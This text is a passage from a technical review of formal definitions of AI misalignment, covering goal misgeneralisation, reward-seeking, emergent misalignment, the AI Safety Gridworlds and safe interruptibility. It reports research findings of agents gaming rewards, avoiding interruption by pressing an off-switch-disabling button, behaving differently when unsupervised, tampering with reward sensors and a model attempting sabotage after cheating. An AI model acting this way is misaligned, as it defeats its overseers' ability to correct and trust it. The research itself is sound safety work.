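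In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why such exceptions matter. They call a situation "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly in it and still lose more than $C$ under the true goal. Suppose these situations make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Because training is imperfect, suppose also that it can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, one of these acceptable policies pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ of true return.

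Suppose the kitchen is on the right in 1 percent of the training houses. A robot that always goes left loses 0.6 per step in those houses and nothing in the others, for an average loss of 0.006 per step. Training may end with this policy if a shortfall of up to 0.01 is allowed. If the kitchen is on the right in 90 percent of the houses in deployment, the same robot loses an average of 0.54 per step.

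Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the training situations in which the agent has the most regret. The adversary would pick houses with the kitchen on the right until the robot learned to look for the kitchen. If the robot can see the layout, a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ in any mix of houses. The guarantee also requires that the designers can create the distinguishing situations in training and that the reward is correct in them. In the paper's experiments, agents trained with current methods of this kind misgeneralised less than agents trained in the ordinary way, though the methods sometimes failed.

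### Reward as a cause and reward as a target

The robot that always goes left isn't seeking high readings. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained agents in general won't be primarily motivated by reward. He has in mind policy-gradient methods, the kind that trained the CoinRun agents. In the simplest of them, a run with return $G$ changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

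$$G\;\nabla_\theta\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Training makes actions from high-return runs more likely in similar situations. The return only scales the update, and the update formula doesn't require the policy to represent reward. If a robot earned all its reward by working in the kitchen, training strengthened whatever led it to work in the kitchen. Training never strengthened plans to open the casing and lock the reward reading at 1, because the robot never carried one out.

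Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. He argues that training doesn't necessarily produce such agents just because it selects for getting a lot of reward, since it selects just as strongly for everything that went along with reward in training, such as reaching the kitchen or going left. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who mainly want that. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the policy with the highest reward, but they don't refute his argument, because they assume far more exploration than an agent in the real world could survive. They do fit the Q-learning agent of Everitt and colleagues that got stuck on a corrupt tile, since it had a million steps to explore 25 tiles.

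If Turner is right, some of the earlier results lose a premise and others don't:

| Earlier result | What it assumes about the agent | If reward only shapes the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected misalignment | Its utility is its return | The formula holds, but the agent's utility has to come from another source |
| Regret bound for unrestricted corruption | Nothing | Holds for every policy |
| The "RL agent" that settles in a corrupt state | It maximises expected observed reward | No longer describes trained agents in general |
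| Hackable pairs of rewards | Nothing | Holds, because it compares rewards over a set of policies |
| The argument that advanced agents will seize their reward | It acts on its guesses about where reward comes from | Needs a separate reason to expect this |
| Decoupled approval | Training strengthens actions that earn approval | Holds, and fits Turner's account well |

When an agent learns a misaligned goal from a correct reward, formal results about policies still hold, because they apply however the policy was produced. Results that predict an agent's behavior from its assumed goal lose a premise.

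### Why training might still produce reward-seekers

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, starts from the more general principle that training favours a motivation when the behaviour it causes leads to that motivation being selected. Its *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural candidate because the goal is simple and needs no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. It adds that the same two properties make several neighbouring goals plausible. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that this approach leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them.

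The reply is strongest when the reward is faulty. As long as reward and task agree throughout training, an agent that seeks reward and one that tries to do the task receive the same reward, and Turner's point about selection holds. But if the grader can be fooled in some sessions, the reward-seeking agent receives more reward in those sessions, and each one pushes training towards reward-seeking. A training process with many small errors in its reward may therefore be more likely than an error-free one to produce an agent that cares about reward.

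Language models also differ from the agents Turner had in mind, and he notes that he hadn't analysed them. They have learned about reward and grading before reinforcement learning begins, so it can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, cites evidence that several frontier models reasoned explicitly during training about what the grader wanted, without any special prompt. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because a model that only wants to finish its task also has reason to think about who will judge the work. The models that Denison and colleagues trained to game easier tasks very rarely altered their own reward, which fits Turner's view better.

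*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes reward tampering as a possible kind of goal misgeneralisation. A robot that learned from a correct sensor, and later makes the sensor always read 1 and leaves the kitchen, satisfies the definition of Shah and colleagues. It also satisfies the definition of Langosco and colleagues if the reward that has to be low in the test is the true reward, which is 0, but not if it is the observed reward, which is 1.

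### One behaviour, many utility functions

Expected misalignment compares the designer's utility function with the agent's. If the agent's isn't simply its return, someone has to infer it from behaviour, which is as ambiguous for machines as it is for the people in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A robot that always stands in the shower might be any of these:

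- a perfect maximiser of a reward that is highest in the shower
- a perfect minimiser of a reward that is lowest in the shower
- a creature of habit with no preferences at all

All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Preferring the simplest one doesn't help much, because turning a maximiser of $R$ into a minimiser of $-R$ takes only two changes of sign. Measured against the designers' utilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the three explanations give different misalignments, and observing the robot for longer won't show which is right.

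Langosco and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming how an agent with a given goal behaves. A common choice is to assume that a trajectory's probability is proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, which rules out agents that minimise $R$. This assumption about rationality is reasonable for a trained agent, but no behaviour can confirm it.

Experiments can resolve other ambiguities. The CoinRun agents might have learned to go right or to go to the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, suggesting that it had learned to go right. Yet the agent's critic, the network that predicts future reward and guides the training of the policy, gave its highest values just before the wall. The presence of the coin made no discernible difference to those values. The policy and the critic had thus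 learned different proxies, so the agent had no single utility function to compare with the designers'.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that trained agents chose between objects fairly consistently. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach objects of a given colour and shape. Most agents were trained on one goal and then another. Each agent then chose between two objects in mazes it hadn't trained on, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Brown and Young gave every object a score and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the rest, although training didn't require consistent choices between objects.

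A single scale of preferences is therefore a fair approximation for these agents, but that scale isn't the final training reward. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked, and swapping the order of the stages could change the result considerably.

### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

Instead of asking which goal a policy has, one can fix a goal and measure how well it explains the policy. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) does this with "soft-optimal" policies, which choose better actions more often without always choosing the best. For a single choice among $n$ actions with utility $U$, its measure comes to

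$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\log\pi_\beta(a)-\log\tfrac1n\Big],\qquad \pi_\beta(a)\propto e^{\beta U(a)}$$

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better one can predict a policy from the goal than by guessing uniformly, with the degree of rationality $\beta$ chosen to give the best fit. Negative values of $\beta$ are allowed because the measure covers every expected utility that a policy can attain, including the lowest.

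Applied to the original robot, whose sensor reads 1 in the shower, the measure gives these values in natural logarithms (the numbers are not the paper's):

| Policy | With respect to the true reward | With respect to the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Always kitchen | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| Always hall | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| Always shower | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Uniform choice | 0 | 0 |

The kitchen robot scores the maximum for the true reward and almost nothing for the readings, as it should. But the shower robot also scores the maximum for the true reward, because the shower is the worst room and a perfect minimiser is as predictable as a perfect maximiser. A high score therefore means only that the goal is relevant to the behaviour. To measure alignment, a designer would also need the sign of $\beta$, which distinguishes a maximiser from a minimiser.

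*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) measures goal-directedness without specifying a goal in advance. It compares how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies in a deterministic MDP, one more goal-directed than the other. For example, the less goal-directed way could draw policies uniformly, and the other could draw a reward function at random and take its best policy. If the robot can move from any of three rooms to any other or stay put, it has 27 deterministic policies. Going to the kitchen from every room and staying there is the best policy for a third of all random rewards, so the ratio of the two probabilities is $\tfrac13$ to $\tfrac1{27}$, or 9. Circling from kitchen to hall to shower is never best, so its ratio is 0. These ratios depend on how the rewards are drawn, much as the test of Langosco and colleagues depends on its priors.

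### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that they also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called the effect emergent misalignment. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes their test questions, which include 24 open-ended prompts and variants of them and 48 others on subjects such as creative writing, vulnerable users and medical advice. The model answers most questions 100 times, and a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Later studies commonly count an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50.

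This experiment comes closest to measuring $\delta$-alignment, the probability that a random output fails a verifier. The judging model is the verifier, and the misalignment rate estimates $\delta$ for the chosen questions, excluding incoherent answers. The experiment does not test goal misgeneralisation, because the training data were themselves harmful. It also does not show the kind of coherent goal that Shah and colleagues require, since the same model answers many questions normally.

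In the Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model that cheated on coding tasks went on to attempt sabotage. Where the cheating replaced an honest solution, it was reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it. The sabotage earned no reward, so it resembles misgeneralisation, but from a reward that was already faulty. The study also bears on Turner's argument, because giving the model permission to cheat limited the spread of misbehaviour even though cheating still earned reward. The reward alone therefore didn't determine what the model learned.

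*Position* (2026) calls for stronger evidence on emergent misalignment, and its results make the size and meaning of the effect less certain. It reports results from fine-tuning on data without malicious content. Training on aesthetic preferences gave 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones (5.88 percent), and training on scatological preferences gave 47 out of 1,039 (4.52 percent). An earlier study that used deliberately misaligned code found 4.01 percent. At rates this low, a harmful answer is weak evidence that the model learned something harmful from its training data.

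*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. At first, a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once. But after the researchers evened out superficial differences between the datasets without changing their meaning, the models could again cycle repeatedly between misalignment and realignment.

The way harmful material is presented can matter more than its content. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), the model received eight harmful examples in its prompt and no further training. When examples about finance were presented as demonstrations of how to answer, 32.4 percent of scored answers were misaligned, compared with 0.7 percent when the same text was presented as documents. For sports, the figures were 33.8 and 1.0 percent. A model that continues a pattern of bad answers in one conversation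 may have no lasting goal.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. They could predict a fine-tuned model's alignment scores from the activations that the same questions produced in the model before fine-tuning. Some of the pattern therefore comes from the original model rather than the narrow training.

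A single rate hides this unevenness. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways, and that a low rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. The rate also depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and it can count a loss of ability as a change in behaviour. Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues designed their definitions to separate these two, but the usual test for emergent misalignment relies only on the coherence score to do this, and a model can write a fluent answer that is factually wrong.

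## How the definitions cover the standard lists of AI safety problems

Lists of AI safety problems usually name a failure by what goes wrong, such as a broken vase or a disabled off-switch, without stating which mathematical quantity is in error. Three lists from 2016 to 2018 are a good test of how many problems the formal definitions cover, because each list sorts the problems by a different principle.

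### Three lists

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, deal only with accidents, in which a designer had a task in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. Their example is a fictional robot that cleans an office, and they sort five problems by where in the design process something went wrong:

- The objective is wrong. The robot knocks over a vase because that makes cleaning faster (negative side effects), or covers a mess with something it can't see through (reward hacking).
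- The objective is right but too expensive to check often. The robot should throw away candy wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask about every object (scalable oversight).
- The objective is right, but the robot learns badly. It pushes a wet mop into an electrical outlet to see what happens (safe exploration), or cleans a factory floor with methods it learned in an office (distributional shift).

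Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, turned eight problems into small games on grids of at most ten by ten cells. They kept four of the five problems and left out scalable oversight, which was harder to express as a grid. The other four games cover safe interruptibility, the absent supervisor, self-modification and robustness to adversaries.

In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) compared nine research agendas, some of which they inferred from publications. They found seven recurring clusters of problems: value specification, reliability, corrigibility (whether an agent cooperates when people correct it), security, safe learning, intelligibility and consequences for society. They treated reward hacking and side effects as parts of value specification.

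### A score the agent never sees

Each gridworld has a reward function $R$, which the agent observes, and a performance function $R^*$, which it doesn't. The performance function measures what the designers want, including safety, so $R$ corresponds to $\hat R$ and $R^*$ to $\dot R$. Leike and colleagues call a problem a specification problem if the two functions differ and a robustness problem if they are identical. In a robustness problem, the difficulty is earning the reward at all.

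"AI Safety Gridworlds" reports training two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each grid. In the boat race, the agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while performance counts progress around the track. Both algorithms learned to step back and forth on one arrow. In the tomato garden, the reward counts plants that look watered, and both algorithms learned to put a bucket over the agent's head, which makes all the plants look watered.

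One can object that these tests are unfair because they judge the agent by a score it cannot observe. Leike and colleagues answer that they want agents to follow the spirit of an objective, not the letter. That is reasonable, but by the No Free Lunch theorem for corrupted rewards, an agent can do this only with knowledge from outside the reward signal. A2C and Rainbow had no such knowledge, whereas language models have a great deal. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of the grids without describing the objective or the safety problem.

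Their results for the absent supervisor show that a performance function can miss the problem it is meant to measure. In this grid, a short path to the goal crosses a tile that subtracts 30 points from the observed reward if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. The performance function subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 in observed reward and 13.39 in hidden performance, a gap of about 15, because the observed reward omits the 30-point penalty in half the episodes. The grid is meant to test whether an agent behaves differently when unsupervised, but all four models took the short path with or without the supervisor.

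Training on the reward may have created that difference. In an unfinished run, the smaller model Qwen2.5-14B reached about 40 in observed reward and 25 in hidden performance. A model that always crossed the tile would lose 15 points per episode to visible punishments, so its observed reward couldn't exceed 35. The trained model seems to have learned to cross the tile only when unwatched.

Whether a problem counts as specification or robustness also depends on how the performance function is defined. In one grid, a flask of whisky is worth 5 points but makes the agent act at random most of the time afterwards. Leike and colleagues count the 5 points in both the reward and performance functions, which makes this a robustness problem. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) subtracts them from performance, which makes it a specification problem. The same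 paper sets the two functions equal in the off-switch grid, where Leike and colleagues let them differ.

### Which definition covers which problem

The table assigns the main entries of the three lists to the definition that fits best. (The assignments don't come from the lists.)

| Problem | Lists | Closest definition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking or gaming | 2016, 2017, 2018 | Hackable pair of rewards | Some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one |
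| Side effects | 2016, 2017, 2018 | Reward corruption, hackable pair | The reward omits a cost |
| Absent supervisor | 2017 | Reward corruption | A punishment is missing when nobody watches |
| Scalable oversight | 2016 | Reward corruption, in part | The agent guesses the reward where nobody checks, and can guess wrong |
| Self-modification | 2017, 2018 | Self-corruption awareness | The reward is right, but an action changes the agent's later policy |
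| Interruption and correction | 2017, 2018 | Safe interruptibility, for interruption only | The reward is right, but interruptions distort what the agent learns |
| Safe exploration | 2016, 2017, 2018 | None | The harm comes before the agent has learned the reward |
| Distributional shift | 2016, 2017, 2018 | Goal misgeneralisation, in some cases | The agent may keep a wrong goal or lose its competence |
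| Adversaries and security | 2017, 2018 | Corruption budget, in some cases | An adversary may attack something other than the reward |
| Intelligibility | 2018 | None | It concerns what people can understand about a decision |
| Consequences for society | 2018 | None | No single utility function measures them |

### Side effects

Amodei and colleagues point out that a reward that mentions only the task amounts to indifference about everything else. Suppose the household robot's shortest route to the kitchen takes it past a vase, which it knocks over. This route earns an observed reward of 8, and a detour that spares the vase earns 7.2. If the designers would give up 3 to keep the vase, the true values are 5 and 7.2. The sensor is accurate and the program runs as written, but leaving the vase out of the reward has produced a reward gap, so the robot takes the wrong route.

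The designers could add the vase to the reward, but they can't add every object that a robot might damage, so Amodei and colleagues suggest an impact penalty, which is a general penalty for changing the environment. Let the penalty be $\lambda$ for each thing the robot changes, and suppose its work in the kitchen necessarily changes five things. The direct route is then worth $8-6\lambda$, the detour $7.2-5\lambda$ and doing nothing 0. For any $\lambda$ between 0.8 and 1.44, the robot takes the detour, even though the designers never gave it any information about vases or their value.

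If the work changes ten things, the robot spares the vase only if $\lambda$ is above 0.8 and works only if $\lambda$ is below 0.72, so no value of $\lambda$ makes it do both. A general penalty on changes doesn't distinguish a broken vase from a washed plate. It replaces knowledge of what people value with an assumption that most changes are bad, which Amodei and colleagues defend because the current state of the world may already reflect human preferences.

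The designer also has to decide what counts as a change and what baseline to compare against. A robot that is penalized for any difference from the starting state will resist changes that other people make. Comparing with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. Leike and colleagues add that a robot penalized this way might finish its task and then undo the result, to restore what would have happened without it. The penalty also depends on how the state is described, since a spinning fan is constant in one description and always changing in another.

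Another proposal is to penalise influence, measured by "empowerment", the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry about its future state. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. An agent penalised this way might also break a vase to remove its option of breaking it later. In 2018 Everitt, Lea and Hutter still considered how to measure impact a major open question.

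In the gridworld for side effects, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The short path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, and a longer path leaves it movable. Performance is the reward minus 5 for a box stuck against a wall and 10 for one in a corner. A2C and Rainbow ignored these penalties. The average gap between reward and performance was 6.4 points for GPT-5-mini and 9.5 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, though Çağatan and Zhao don't treat it as important here. If they kept the original penalties, no episode can have a gap of more than 10 points, so the box must have ended up stuck in at least 64 percent of episodes for GPT-5-mini and 95 percent for Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

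### Interruption

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) assume that the designers have written a correct reward function, and ask how human interventions can still teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In their example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot gets the reward of 1 on only about half its trips outside, so it learns to stay indoors.

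Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a change of policy that people impose on the agent, so that it is no longer part of the task. In a Markov decision process, the interrupted version of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a\mid s)=\theta_t\,I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a\mid s)+\big(1-\theta_t\,I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

$I(s)$ is the probability with which the designers want to interrupt the agent in state $s$, and $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ is the policy the agent must follow when interrupted, such as standing still. The factor $\theta_t$ keeps the actual probability of interruption below $I(s)$ for a while, because an agent that people always interrupt at the door, for example, never learns what is outside.

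A policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$, some sequence $\theta_t$ that rises to 1 gives

$$V^{\pi^*}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}(h_{<t})\;\to\;0$$

on the histories $h_{<t}$ that the interrupted policy generates. $V^{\pi}$ is the value of following $\pi$ from that point without any further interruption, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the uninterrupted task. In other words, however often people have interrupted the agent, it comes to act as if they never will again.

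An agent that maximises expected reward fails this test. In the proof, the agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying in one state, or 1 at every step by passing through a second state where an interruption can force it to take an action worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8, and moving is worth 2 if there are no interruptions. If the interruption happens at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so the agent learns to avoid the state where people interrupt it.

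Whether a learning algorithm falls into this trap depends on one term. After a move to state $s'$ with reward $r$, Q-learning and Sarsa adjust their estimates towards different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{t+1})$$

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best next action, even if the agent doesn't take it. Sarsa uses the action $a_{t+1}$ that the agent takes, which may be one imposed by an interruption, so interruptions lower its estimate of any state where they are common. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in finite MDPs where the agent can reach every state from every other, provided it keeps exploring enough. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but they show that a simple modification makes it so.

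The off-switch gridworld supports this. An interruption tile on the agent's path stops it for the rest of the episode with probability one half, and a button off the path disables the tile. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the actions it takes, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. But the same trait makes Rainbow drink the whisky, because it values the flask as if it could walk straight to the gold afterwards and ignores the random behaviour that will follow. A version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update learned to avoid the flask. Interruption and whisky both change the agent's later policy, but designers want the agent to account only for the change caused by whisky. The agent cannot learn from the reward which changes its designers approve of.

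In the interruption problem, the observed reward equals the true one, so nothing counts as misalignment, corruption or hacking under the definitions. Leike and colleagues still expressed the problem as a gap between reward and performance, by counting performance only in episodes without an interruption, where pressing the button is just a detour. They call this an imperfect approximation, which can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted. An agent can also score well by accident. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on this measure because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect and walked straight into it.

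Safe interruptibility covers less than corrigibility. Armstrong (2016), in *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, describes interruptibility as a safe change of policy and corrigibility as a safe change of values, where the agent wants neither to avoid nor to trigger the change. One approach to corrigibility makes the agent uncertain about its reward, so that it treats a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that being off is better. Everitt, Lea and Hutter report that such an agent may ignore the command if it thinks the person is probably mistaken, and that researchers disagree about whether this is desirable.

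### Safe exploration

An agent can learn from a correct reward not to put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, but only after trying it. In the island gridworld, a robot that isn't waterproof has to reach a goal without touching the water. A2C and Rainbow both learned to do this after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Deep reinforcement-learning agents commonly make around a million catastrophic mistakes in training, according to Everitt, Lea and Hutter.

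Regret counts such mistakes, but averaging hides them. An algorithm whose regret grows like $\sqrt t$ loses about 1,000 in a million steps, or 0.001 per step. That loss could come from 1,000 steps on which it loses everything it could have earned. If even one mistake is permanent, many of the theorems no longer apply, because the conditions for learning from decoupled feedback and for safely interruptible Q-learning both require that the agent can get from any state to any other. Orseau and Armstrong's general definition allows permanent mistakes, but it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's present position. A robot that has electrocuted itself therefore still meets the definition, because no policy could earn it any more reward.

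The usual remedy is therefore to constrain what the agent may do while it learns, separately from the reward. On the island, the agent can see its distance from the water, and Leike and colleagues want that distance to stay positive at every step, but neither the reward function nor the performance function includes this condition. Çağatan and Zhao found that small language models trained on the island learned to head for the water, apparently because they misidentified it as the goal and because a short episode that ends in the water loses fewer points than a long one spent wandering. Since the performance function is the same as the reward function, the grid still counts as a robustness problem, though it looks very much like a misspecified reward.

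Everitt, Lea and Hutter describe work in which people labelled examples of dangerous actions and a neural network learned to block similar ones. This prevented every catastrophe in simple settings and many in more complex ones. The labelled examples replaced the agent's own early mistakes, so someone had to know beforehand what a catastrophe looked like.

### Distributional shift

An agent in a situation unlike its training can fail for several reasons. A robot that learned to go left because the kitchen was always on the left has the wrong goal, and it pursues that goal competently in a house where the rooms are swapped. This is called goal misgeneralisation. A second robot might have the right goal, reaching the kitchen, but bump into unfamiliar furniture. This robot has lost its competence, and no definition of misalignment applies to it. A third might rely on a reward model that was trained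 on old houses and scores new rooms incorrectly, which is called reward corruption.

In the gridworld for this problem, the agent must cross a lake of lava by a bridge, which moves by one cell between training and testing. In the test, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. A lasting preference for the old route might explain running into the lava but probably not bumping into the wall, so most of this looks like lost competence. GPT-5-mini also failed here, in at least one case because it got its position wrong rather than its aim, placing itself level with the gap when it was still below a lava tile.

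Leike and colleagues argue that specification problems deserve priority because an agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems but not to correct a faulty reward. Results from the small language models support the claim about robustness, since training steadily raised their scores on the lava grid at every size. But an incentive works only on an agent that is still learning and has survived its mistakes. Neither condition holds for a system that is deployed with fixed parameters and meets a new situation once.

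### How much one model captures

Mancuso and colleagues write that corrupt reward MDPs "naturally capture" wireheading, side effects, avoidance of supervision and sensory malfunction. This is nearly true by definition, because any outcome that the designers dislike but the reward function does not penalize counts as a corrupt state, provided the state includes a record of what happened.

The definitions easily cover sensor failure and wireheading. They can also represent side effects, but the theorems stop being useful there, because the guarantees for quantilisers and majority votes all need corruption to be rare. If a room with a broken vase is worth less than the same room with the vase intact, and the observed reward ignores vases, then half of all states are corrupt. With ten fragile objects that the reward ignores, only one combination in 1,024 has everything intact, so about 99.9 percent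 of states are corrupt. The detection method of Mancuso and colleagues doesn't help with the vase either, because it looks for rewards that differ too much between similar states, and the observed reward is the same before and after the vase breaks.

The definitions only partly cover avoidance of supervision. In the gridworld, the corrupt states are those where the agent stands on the forbidden tile unobserved. A CRMDP represents the missing punishment in these states well, but not the change in behaviour. The language models that crossed the tile while supervised and those that waited until the supervisor was gone produce the same 15-point gap, although most people would worry far more about the ones that waited.

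Because the model is general, its negative results also apply to side effects, and an agent with only its reward as evidence can't avoid them. The same generality again means that the model doesn't show how to prevent the problem. The model doesn't cover interruption, unsafe exploration or loss of competence, because in each of them the reward can be right in every state.

### Later lists and looser definitions

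Later lists mostly add topics. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes a 2018 scheme by Ortega and Maini that adds assurance to specification and robustness. Assurance concerns whether people can understand a system and keep control of it. The scheme puts the off-switch under assurance, although Leike and colleagues had put it under specification a year earlier. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the list of Amodei and colleagues with a 2022 list by Hendrycks and colleagues, which has four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety includes threats from the system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks.

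These works define their terms in words, and their definitions differ. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, alignment means that an AI's goals match what its designers intended. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* describes specification problems as a divergence between the intended goal and the behaviour that optimisation reveals in practice. The two definitions give different results for the robot that works in the kitchen and hasn't discovered the faulty sensor in the shower. Its goals make it misaligned under the first definition, but its behaviour shows no problem under the second, and its expected misalignment is 0.

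Both verbal definitions give the opposite result for a robot that has the right goal but doesn't know how to open the kitchen door, and expected misalignment is again 0. So the mathematical definition doesn't consistently agree with either verbal one. It also produces a number, whereas the verbal definitions give only a yes or no, with no threshold for how large a mismatch has to be.

### Beyond one agent and one designer

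Amodei and colleagues define an accident in terms of what "a human designer had in mind". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of their problems with real cases and looks for aspects of those cases that existing frameworks neglect. A framework with one designer and one intention cannot represent several kinds of harm.

Misuse is the clearest example of a safety problem that the definitions do not cover. If an owner wants a robot to flood the neighbour's flat and it does so, the robot's utility agrees with the owner's on every history. Misalignment is therefore 0, the reward is uncorrupted, and no proxy diverges from its target. The analyst can treat the neighbour's interests as the true reward, but this replaces the owner's wishes with a moral judgement that none of the definitions supplies.

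Two owners who disagree cause a different difficulty. Suppose one values the robot's time in the kitchen at 0.8 and in the hall at 0.2, and the other has the reverse values. A robot that serves the first owner perfectly is misaligned with the second by 0.6 in either room. If the true reward is the average of the two, both rooms are worth 0.5 and the robot can't do anything wrong. Choosing the true reward therefore settles the dispute before the definitions are applied.

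Even definitions that work well for one agent are harder to apply to several. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that agents can learn from one another's interruptions, so Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility doesn't extend naturally to a group.

The definitions cover effects on society even less well. Of the agendas that Everitt, Lea and Hutter compared, only the Future of Life Institute's included legal, economic, political and military consequences. A thousand household robots might each do exactly what their owners want and still put the town's cleaners out of work, but the misalignment of each robot, and therefore the average, would be 0.
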